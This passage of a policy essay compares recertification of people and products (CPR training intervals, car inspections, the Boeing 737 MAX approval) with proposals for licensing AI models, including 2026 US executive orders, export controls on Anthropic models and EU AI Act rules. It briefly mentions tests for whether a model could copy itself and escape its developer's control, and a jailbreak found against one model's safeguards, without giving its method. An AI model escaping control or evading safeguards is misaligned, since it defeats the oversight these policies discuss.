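- 26% of those who practiced every three months
- 21% of those who practiced every six months
- 15% of those who practiced once a year

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others. The other three are harder to rank. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between quarterly and yearly practice was about five nurses, which could easily be chance.

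Veeva's *Optimal training frequency for attainment and maintenance of high quality CPR*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 244 nurses, so about a third are missing from the results. The American Heart Association notes that attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. If the less committed nurses dropped out of the monthly group, monthly practice would look more effective than it was. But even if 40% of that group left and none of them could have met the standard, its success rate would still be about 35%, above the 26% for quarterly practice.

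By the end of the year, nurses in the monthly group had also practiced more recently and far more often than those in the yearly group, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, kept the amount of practice equal by giving 475 nursing students four sessions each, at daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly intervals. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a review of 20 studies, summarizes the result as favoring spread-out practice over bunched practice, with deeper compressions three months later. Spacing seems to help even when the number of sessions stays the same.

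The sessions can be very short. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance* (2011), a trial with 606 students, six minutes of practice a month was enough to maintain or improve their skills for a year. Students who didn't practice became significantly worse at compressing the chest deeply enough between the ninth and twelfth months.

Monthly practice may not be necessary everywhere. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals and suggested that six months may be enough. The three-month and six-month groups in Ontario also had similar results, though few nurses in either group reached the standard.

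### From a two-yearly course to 15 minutes a quarter

The American Heart Association now offers hospitals the Resuscitation Quality Improvement (RQI) program, which replaces the occasional long course with frequent practice. Staff do a 15-minute skills session every quarter, according to the association's *Resuscitation Quality*. That adds up to two hours over two years, so it needn't take more of a nurse's time than a course lasting several hours. Each session is also a test, because the manikin scores it.

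The association's 2025 guidelines say that CPR skills often decline within three months of training. They recommend short booster sessions for anyone who learns in a single long course, and call it reasonable to replace that course with shorter sessions spread over time. They don't name one best interval. The evidence for boosters includes seven randomized trials that compared practice every one to six months with no practice. No study has directly compared a spaced course with a single long one for basic life support.

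Lee also favors spaced practice, but warns that several of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias. A review of children's CPR training, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found no consensus on how often to retrain. It notes that frequent sessions cost more and can lead people to drop out.

### Whether better scores save lives

In 2018 the association believed that RQI could save another 50,000 lives a year if every American hospital adopted it, according to Cardiovascular Business, a trade publication. That was never very plausible, because it would have meant doubling the survival rate. AL-Helih and colleagues cite an estimate of about 200,000 cardiac arrests a year in American hospitals, and the association itself puts the survival rate for those patients at about 25%.

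The best evidence so far shows no improvement in survival. Paul Chan and colleagues compared 18 hospitals that adopted RQI with 107 similar hospitals that didn't, using nearly 50,000 cardiac arrests from 2017 to 2023. *Resuscitation Quality Improvement Program Fails to Improve In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Survival Outcomes* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that survival to discharge fell from 25.3% to 21.2% in the RQI hospitals over the two years after adoption, and from 25.0% to 21.5% in the others. The adjusted odds of survival were 5% lower with RQI, not a meaningful difference. RQI hospitals also didn't restart more patients' hearts.

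Chan's team had no data on how well individual staff performed CPR, so the program may have failed to improve their technique at the bedside, or improved it without saving more patients. Survival also depends on how soon someone notices the arrest, what caused it and how well the hospital treats the patient afterward. With only 18 RQI hospitals in the study, chance could probably also have hidden a gain of one percentage point, which would save about 2,000 lives a year nationwide.

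The 2025 guidelines also cite an observational study of newborn care in which infant deaths fell after staff began weekly practice sessions of three to five minutes. The study was not randomized, so other changes in the same hospitals might explain the fall.

Teaching more people to respond doesn't reliably raise survival either. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival*, reports that a large education program for the public and ambulance services in North Carolina did not raise survival. The program tested broader training rather than more frequent refreshers.

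According to the guidelines, prompt CPR and use of a defibrillator can double a patient's chance of survival, but a hospital can't assume that a 30-point rise in manikin scores will save a predictable number of patients.

### Choosing an interval

To see what a regulator gains by shortening the interval between sessions, suppose every session brings everyone up to standard, and half of those still up to standard fall below it every six months.

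| Time between sessions | Sessions in two years | Up to standard just before the next session | Up to standard on an average day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 1 | 6% | 34% |
| 12 months | 2 | 25% | 54% |
| 6 months | 4 | 50% | 72% |
| 3 months | 8 | 71% | 85% |
| 1 month | 24 | 89% | 94% |

On any given day, two thirds of the people with a valid two-year certificate couldn't meet the standard it certifies. Moving to yearly sessions adds one session every two years and raises the share who could meet the standard by 20 percentage points. Moving from quarterly to monthly sessions adds 16 sessions over the same period and raises that share by less than 10 points, which might be worth it for an intensive care team but not for an office first aider.

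Real skills don't fade this smoothly. In Jordan, most of the loss came in the first month, and the nurses tested at six months did little or no worse than those tested at three. When skills fade this way, cutting the interval from two years to six months would achieve very little on its own, because most people would be below standard again within weeks. The extra sessions would help mainly if each one made the skill last longer than the one before.

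Anderson, Gaetz and Statz (2012), in *CPR skill retention of first aid attendants within the workplace*, concluded that repetition may matter more than the number of days since training. (This is not the Anderson who led the Ontario trial.) They doubted that more frequent certification was necessarily the best remedy. For skills like CPR, a few minutes of practice with feedback every month or quarter will probably do more than a stricter exam every other year. The exam is still useful for finding people whom practice hasn't helped.

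The interval can vary from person to person. Lee's review includes a randomized trial in which nursing students on personalized schedules retained their skills better. A hospital with sensor-equipped manikins could do something similar by having a nurse who barely passes return in one month and one who passes easily return in six.

### Why driving is different

Most drivers steer, brake and judge gaps in traffic several times a week. A commuter who passed her road test ten years ago has probably driven for thousands of hours since, while a nurse on a quiet ward may not have done CPR once in that time. The speed at which CPR skills fade therefore doesn't justify making every driver repeat the road test every two years.

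Frequent use doesn't guarantee good technique, however. The critical care nurses in Jordan presumably saw more cardiac arrests than their colleagues on general wards, though the researchers didn't count, and at every interval at least 73% of them still failed. Practice works best with feedback on mistakes. Drivers get little of it, since they can follow too closely for years without crashing.

Drivers also have a few skills they hardly ever use, such as controlling a skid or braking at full force. These probably fade much as CPR skills do, but an ordinary road test wouldn't measure them. Airline and reactor crews rehearse rare emergencies in simulators.

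Drivers who have kept their license but not driven for years are the most like someone with an old CPR card. A refresher lesson before they start driving again would directly address their lack of practice.

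## Certifying machines: car inspections and aircraft designs

Machines change after an inspector approves them for different reasons than people do. Their parts wear out, and an owner or manufacturer can modify them. Car inspections mostly look for wear. Aviation regulators also approve an aircraft's design and review it again when the manufacturer changes it.

### Norway's trial of car inspections

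The best evidence on car inspections comes from a randomized trial that Stein Fosser, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, published in 1992. Norway inspected few cars on a fixed schedule at the time, so Fosser could assign about 204,000 cars, first registered between 1978 and 1980, to three groups. Inspectors checked 46,000 cars every year for three years, another 46,000 only once, in 1986, and the other 112,000 not at all.

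Fosser counted accidents over four years, using insurers' records. The inspected cars were in better technical condition than the others, but accident rates in the three groups did not differ significantly. Berger's short French review, *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, adds that the accidents were about equally serious, judging by repair costs, and that the trial could detect differences larger than 3%.

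Cars in the group without scheduled inspections were still subject to random roadside checks by Norwegian officials, which covered up to 20% of all vehicles a year, according to Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries*. At that rate, about half of the cars in this group would have had at least one roadside check within three years. The trial therefore measured the benefit of adding scheduled inspections to frequent roadside ones. Some cars also missed their assigned inspections, which would have made the groups more alike.

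The 3% limit matters because inspections could probably never prevent many crashes. *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that police noted a failed vehicle part in about 2% of American crashes. Investigators who examined crashed vehicles more thoroughly found a failure in 6.8%, though it hadn't necessarily caused the crash. If inspections prevented a third of these crashes, the total would fall by 0.7% to 2.3%, which is probably too small a drop for even Norway's trial to detect. Yet preventing 1% of American road deaths would save more than 300 lives a year.

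### How cars can improve without fewer crashes

Most crashes are caused by drivers rather than vehicle defects. In a later Norwegian study of 253,098 cars, Christensen and Elvik found that a defect was associated with an accident rate only about 3% higher. If half of all cars had a defect and inspectors got every one repaired, accidents would fall by about 1.5%. The benefit might be smaller still, because people who neglect their brakes may also drive carelessly, and repairs wouldn't change how they drive.

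Christensen and Elvik also found that inspections greatly reduced the number of defects. Yet accident rates were 2.6% higher after one inspection (95% confidence interval from 0.7% lower to 6.0% higher) and 8.4% higher after two (3.9% to 13.2% higher). They suggested that drivers might take more risks in a car they trust, but called this speculation. Another possible explanation is that a car wrecked in an accident never reaches its next inspection, so a study limited to inspected cars would miss some accidents that happened before the inspection.

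Some inspections are also too quick to find much. GAO cites a North Carolina study in which inspections took five minutes on average, when a thorough one should take 15 to 30. Private garages do the inspections in almost every state that requires them. They can make money by recommending unnecessary repairs, or save time by passing cars they have barely looked at. Still, some of the failures are serious. Virginia's inspectors failed over 1.4 million vehicles in 2014, about half of them for brake problems.

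A car can also deteriorate soon after it passes inspection. If that mattered much, crash risk should rise with time since the last inspection. In *Effekten af periodisk syn på ulykkesrisikoen* (2023), Olesen, Øhlenschlæger and colleagues tested this in Denmark, where cars need an inspection at four years old and every two years after that. They compared 72,089 cars that had crashed with randomly chosen cars of the same age, weight and make. Overall, they found no link between crash risk and time since inspection. The risk was 3% higher three to six months after an inspection than just after one, but the difference was barely significant.

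The Danish study included only cars whose owners had followed the inspection rules, so it can't show how neglected cars would affect the crash rate if Denmark abolished inspections. It also lacked registration numbers for about a third of the vehicles in crashes, which could have hidden a small effect.

### States that stopped inspecting

Car inspections in the United States have a similar history to driver retesting. The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the federal government withhold highway money from states without an inspection program, and 31 states and the District of Columbia had one by the mid-1970s. Congress limited that power in 1976, and by July 2015 only 16 states still had programs.

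More states have since loosened their rules. West Virginia moved from yearly inspections to one every two years in 2024. Texas ended safety inspections for non-commercial vehicles in January 2025, and New Hampshire ended its car inspections in 2026, as DeWitt (2026) reports in *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits*. In *Follow Up Testimony* to Vermont's legislature, Collin (2026) could not find any state that had made its rules stricter.

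New Jersey's repeal in August 2010 is the best studied. In *It's No Accident* (2018), Hoagland and Woolley compared the state with a weighted mixture of states that had kept inspections, including New York, Massachusetts and Virginia. They chose the weights so that the mixture's record before the repeal resembled New Jersey's. By the end of 2015, deaths in crashes involving car failure had not risen significantly in New Jersey relative to the mixture. The result held when they left out neighboring states, where New Jersey's cars also drive.

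But such deaths are rare and police miss many defects, so the study could have failed to detect a modest increase. There are some signs that cars got worse. Insurance Journal's *Car Safety Tickets on Rise in New Jersey* (2015) reports that police wrote nearly 39% more tickets for damaged windshields and 10% more for worn tires. But tickets for faulty brakes fell, and the number of tickets depends on how hard police look for defects.

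Texas no longer requires safety inspections for noncommercial vehicles, but their owners must still pay a $7.50 "replacement fee," according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Vehicle Safety Inspection Program Changes Now in Effect* (2025). The state still requires safety inspections for commercial vehicles and emissions tests in its major metropolitan areas. A study for the state by CTR, a transportation research center at the University of Texas, had stressed the value of inspecting old cars. It found that among vehicles in crashes, deaths per vehicle were about three times higher for those with defects than for others. That doesn't show that inspections save lives, because old cars have more defects and also protect their occupants less.

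Even Texas may be too small to settle the question. It has about 4,000 road deaths a year, and chance alone typically moves a number that size by about 60. Researchers would struggle to detect a 1% increase from the repeal, or 40 deaths a year, but would have a much better chance of detecting a 5% increase.

One recent study does find an effect of about that size. *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023) analyzed fatal crashes across the United States from 1980 to 2015. After allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends, it estimates that inspection programs were associated with 5.5% fewer deaths per registered vehicle (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 10.6%). A second model, with fewer control variables but more years of data, gives 2.8%.

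The 5.5% estimate is hard to believe because police recorded a vehicle fault in just over 3% of the fatal crashes in the study's data. Even if the true share were 6.8%, inspections would have to prevent four out of five deaths in those crashes for the estimate to be right.

The researchers also tried to show that inspections caused the difference, by using past rates of speeding and drunk driving in fatal crashes to predict which states had inspection programs. This works only if those rates affect later deaths solely through inspections, but the researchers say that high rates also lead to more policing and safer road designs. CITA, which represents inspection organizations, partly supported the study, according to CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* (2023). A benefit of 1% or 2% would be consistent with both this study and Norway's trial.

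### Approving an aircraft design

A car inspector checks whether one car still works as its maker intended, so if a whole model has badly designed steering, every car might pass. Aviation regulators check the design and the individual aircraft separately. In the United States, the FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate after the manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that it meets the safety rules. Each aircraft built to that design then gets its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid as long as the owner maintains the aircraft properly. A private plane generally needs an inspection every year, while airlines follow a continuous maintenance program.

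A type certificate has no expiry date, and Boeing has held the one for the 737 since 1967. The FAA reviews the design again when the manufacturer wants to change it, which is a kind of event-triggered re-examination.

How much the FAA reviews depends on the changed-product rule, section 21.101 of its regulations. The rule starts by assuming that a changed aircraft must meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, not the ones the original design met. But the manufacturer can use older standards in three situations:

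- The change is not significant. A change normally counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.
- The change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer standard would be impractical or would add little to safety.

If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine almost the whole design again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

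These exceptions have a sensible purpose. If fitting a better engine meant bringing every part of a 50-year-old design up to date, a manufacturer might keep selling the old engine. But they also give manufacturers a reason to keep modifying old designs and to describe the changes as small.

The FAA can also act on a design that nobody has changed. When it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive can require inspections, a new part or new instructions for pilots, and can ground the aircraft until the owner complies. European regulators have the same power. In November 2025 they ordered urgent fixes to Airbus A320-family jets after Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, and the fix for most was to restore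 an earlier version of the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to give the 737 larger, more efficient engines instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers mounted the engines higher and further forward. When the nose was pitched steeply up, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to keep raising the nose toward a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

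The FAA assessed the MAX as an amendment to the 1967 type certificate and approved the first version in March 2017. It applied many newer standards but accepted older ones for some features, including parts of the system that alerts pilots to faults. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA did much of the detailed checking. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if they couldn't.

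Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. At first, the software could act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS relied on just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

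The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. The flight manual didn't explain MCAS to pilots.

Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the confusing alarms that a failed sensor would also set off.

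On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta, Indonesia, with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond in an emergency directive but left the software unchanged. In December, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total from both crashes to 346. The pilots did switch off the tail motor, but they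 couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. MCAS activated again after they turned the power back on.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States followed on March 13. Nearly 400 aircraft were out of service for at least 20 months. In November 2020, the FAA let the MAX fly again once airlines had installed new software and trained their pilots in a simulator. The new MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

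Both aircraft that crashed were less than five months old. Better maintenance might have caught Lion Air's bad sensor, but no routine inspection would have found the underlying fault, because MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it.

A shared design fault also spreads risk differently from wear. Suppose each of 400 cars has a 1% chance of bad brakes. On average, four cars will have them. If an aircraft design has a 1% chance of a serious fault, the average number of faulty aircraft in a fleet of 400 is also four, but the actual number is either zero or 400. Inspecting 40 of the cars gives a fair idea of the condition of the rest. Inspectors would learn nothing about the design by checking 40 of the aircraft for wear, but one good test of the design could protect all 400. Many copies of one AI model would share a fault in the same way as aircraft of one design.

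Individual inspections still matter for faults that arise in the factory. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX over Oregon because Boeing's workers hadn't put back four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected each one, and some of those inspections found loose bolts.

### Retesting after a change

Congress responded to the MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command, and about important changes to them. The FAA has to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalizes managers who improperly pressure them. The act also required the agency to review its assumptions about how pilots respond to failures, and to assess how a change affects the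 whole aircraft, not only the changed part.

The law also required any new airliner approved after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, and Congress exempted them just before the deadline in exchange for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The exemption kept the cockpits similar for pilots who fly several versions, but it also showed how hard it is to hold an old design to a new standard.

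A review at fixed intervals would have been a poor substitute for a better review of the change. If the FAA had re-examined the 737 every five years, the reviews might have fallen in 2015, before Boeing extended MCAS, and in 2020, after both crashes. Treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not have guaranteed safety either. The Boeing 787 was a new design with its own type certificate, and the FAA grounded it in January 2013, less than 18 months after approving it, because its batteries had overheated.

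Retesting after a change depends on someone reporting the change and judging how much it matters. The manufacturer knows the most about the change but also has the most to gain from calling it minor. A series of small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a full review. Rules on modified AI systems have to deal with both problems. One safeguard is to compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, not just with its immediate predecessor. Another is to make the manufacturer list the assumptions behind the original approval and show that each still holds. For MCAS, that would have meant rechecking after the 2016 change whether pilots could counter a false activation in time.

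## Licensing proposals and approval rules for AI models

Aviation regulators approve pilots, airlines and aircraft designs separately. A licensing law for AI would also have to specify what it covers, and proposals differ on this. The main options are:

- The developer. A company would need permission to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One license would cover everything it makes.
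- A training run. The company would need permission each time it starts training a large new model.
- A model's release. Anyone could train a model, but offering it to customers would require approval.
- The user. People would have to qualify before using a powerful model.

Suppose a company starts training a model in January, gives its own staff access in April, releases it in June and modifies it in August. A regulator that licenses training has to decide in January, before there is a model to test, so it can look only at the company's plans, its security and how its earlier models behaved. A regulator that licenses releases can test the model, but by June the staff have been using it for two months, and someone could already have stolen it. A developer license covers the whole period, but doesn't show whether the August version is safe.

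Some training providers offer an "AI driver's license" for users, typically a short course on how to prompt a chatbot, check its answers and protect personal data. This is a certification rather than a license, since people can use a chatbot without it. The course may prevent careless mistakes, but someone planning a cyberattack could pass it easily.

### Early proposals and their critics

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the license away from a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He didn't specify how long a license would last.

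Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out a fuller scheme. Developers would assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders examine it. After release, they would keep monitoring the model and respond to new information about what it could do. This monitoring matters because testing can miss dangerous abilities and because users find ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to other software. The paper treated licensing as one way to enforce these standards, and a license could be required for release alone or also for development.

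Many people compared such schemes with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval fits AI poorly in several ways.

A drug is a fixed chemical, so the company and the regulator know what they are testing. With AI, the product could be the trained model, the model with its safety filters, or an app that lets the model browse the web and run programs. Drug trials can look for particular harms in particular patients, but nobody has a full list of the harms a general-purpose model might cause, let alone their probabilities. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the person who takes it, whereas one person's misuse of a model can hurt people who have never used it. One company may also train a model, another adapt it and a third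 build it into a product, so controlling the first company doesn't control the others.

Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval altogether. They thought regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules while testing methods improved.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in a 2023 commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that licensing alone is not enough. A license can protect the big companies that already hold one, and its value depends on the duties attached to it. Wheeler wanted an agency to enforce those duties and update them as the technology changed. Driver licensing has the same limit. California failed to act against many drivers after fatal crashes, although all of them had once qualified for a license.

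### The 2026 executive order and two delayed models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

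Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this as 30 days before public release, but the order counts back from the partners' access, which would normally come earlier. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the draft would make American companies less competitive.

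The arrangement is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to them. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told administration officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, but didn't explain why or describe what had changed to make the model safe.

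OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

### Why critics call this licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-aligned Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime. The think tank says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

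The think tank accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to secret decisions made without clear authority from Congress by an administration that was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. It warns that because the rules are secret, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

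Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from the right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, Ball complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball also thinks delay harms safety, because developers need experience with large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards.

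Ball predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, since the government cleared GPT-5.6 about two weeks after the limited launch and a month before it reportedly finished the framework. But approving the model before finishing the framework also supports the complaint about unknown requirements.

The term "de facto licensing" fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. The Commerce Department used legal force against Anthropic, much as a regulator suspends a license, while OpenAI gave way to a request that it might legally have been free to refuse. The Fable case also resembles an event-triggered re-examination, like the road test that a state can order after a crash. A driver knows what that test involves and what happens if she passes, but judging by Sexton's account, the public never learned what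 Anthropic had to show to get Fable back.

### The administration's account

JURIST reports that the White House contrasted the June order with what it called President Biden's top-down policy, and said it was working "hand-in-hand with American industry". Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, thought the order left companies too free.

On September 29 the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Earlier that month David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said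 that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

These statements are hard to reconcile with the controls on Fable, unless the administration sees the controls as a one-off response to an urgent security problem. That is possible, because Ball and the Center for American Progress both accept that the security concerns were real, and export controls work much faster than a new law. The policy may also be changing, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

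### Mandatory vetting or licensed auditors

Third Way would replace this arrangement with a legal requirement. Under Sexton's proposal, every frontier model would have to pass an independent evaluation before release. Organizations that defend critical infrastructure would get access before the public. Evaluators would keep reviewing the model after release, and any decision to block or clear it would be temporary and, where possible, reversible. Sexton doesn't suggest in the memo how long a decision should last.

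Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. This is true of medicines and reactors, but carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them afterward and can order recalls. Cars are therefore a better precedent for checking AI models after release than for approving them beforehand.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models when companies volunteer them, is one candidate for evaluator. Its budget is $15 million a year, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million. A government office can easily use classified information, but it might take years to make decisions that companies need in weeks. It would also be exposed to pressure from the White House.

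The alternative is to license private auditors, often called independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, takes this approach. An auditor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that nobody would have to decide before a model's release whether to block it. AI companies would also pay their own auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient.

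Ball favors licensed auditors too, and would have them examine the company more than the model. Developers make many models and use some only internally. A future model might change every day and differ from one user to the next, so approval of any one version would soon mean little. Company auditors would still need a standard to apply, and Ball would start with the safety plans that California, New York and Illinois already require the largest developers to publish.

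The obvious weakness is that each company would be measured against rules it wrote itself. Ball accepts this but argues that developers are currently best placed to write the rules, and that auditors working inside several companies would gradually learn what good practice looks like. Reactor owners also test their own operators, but under standards set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Amodei's November plan

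In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most capable models.

Parekh's newsletter commentary *AI* (2026) summarizes the proposal, under which companies would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not just before they sell it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would check for biological, cyber and national security risks and for the danger of losing control of the model. A qualified agency could block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even during training. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train". Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure to prevent the kind of arbitrary,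 secretive decisions that critics of the Fable order complained about.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The gap between 14 and 60 days shows how much extra delay a company may be unwilling to accept unless its rivals have to accept it too.

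According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and can pay for tests and withstand a delay more easily than a small rival. Companies that are already ahead also have the most expertise to offer an agency that is setting thresholds.

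The plan also includes provisions that a company seeking protection would not normally request. The government could stop Anthropic's own training runs, and states could pass stricter laws. Companies that followed the rules could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness. Ball, by contrast, suggests legal protection as one possible reward for passing an audit. Rules for frontier models would also not affect most start-ups, though they could hinder a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

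Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to Amodei's role for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. Sacks would leave safety to the developers, whereas Karpf sees industry influence as a reason for stronger public control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but asks why the company winning the race should help decide its speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei on state laws and liability but thinks Anthropic's own safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If they are, a law modeled on them would be too weak even if nobody had selfish motives.

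### The European Union's rules on repeating an assessment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies when "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices, must be assessed again. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

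A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For some systems, an independent body does the assessment and issues a certificate. Under the 2024 text, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the sensitive uses. The body can extend it only after reassessing the system, so these systems need periodic recertification.

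The expiry rule doesn't reach most of the sensitive uses, including hiring software, because providers assess these themselves and self-assessment produces no certificate that could expire. Hiring software could stay on sale for ten years without a scheduled reassessment.

Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For example, hiring software needs a new assessment if the company starts selling it to banks for deciding on loans. But if software keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial.

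Providers must also monitor their systems' performance for as long as the systems are in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. This could reveal problems that appear even when a system has not been modified, for example because the people applying for jobs have changed.

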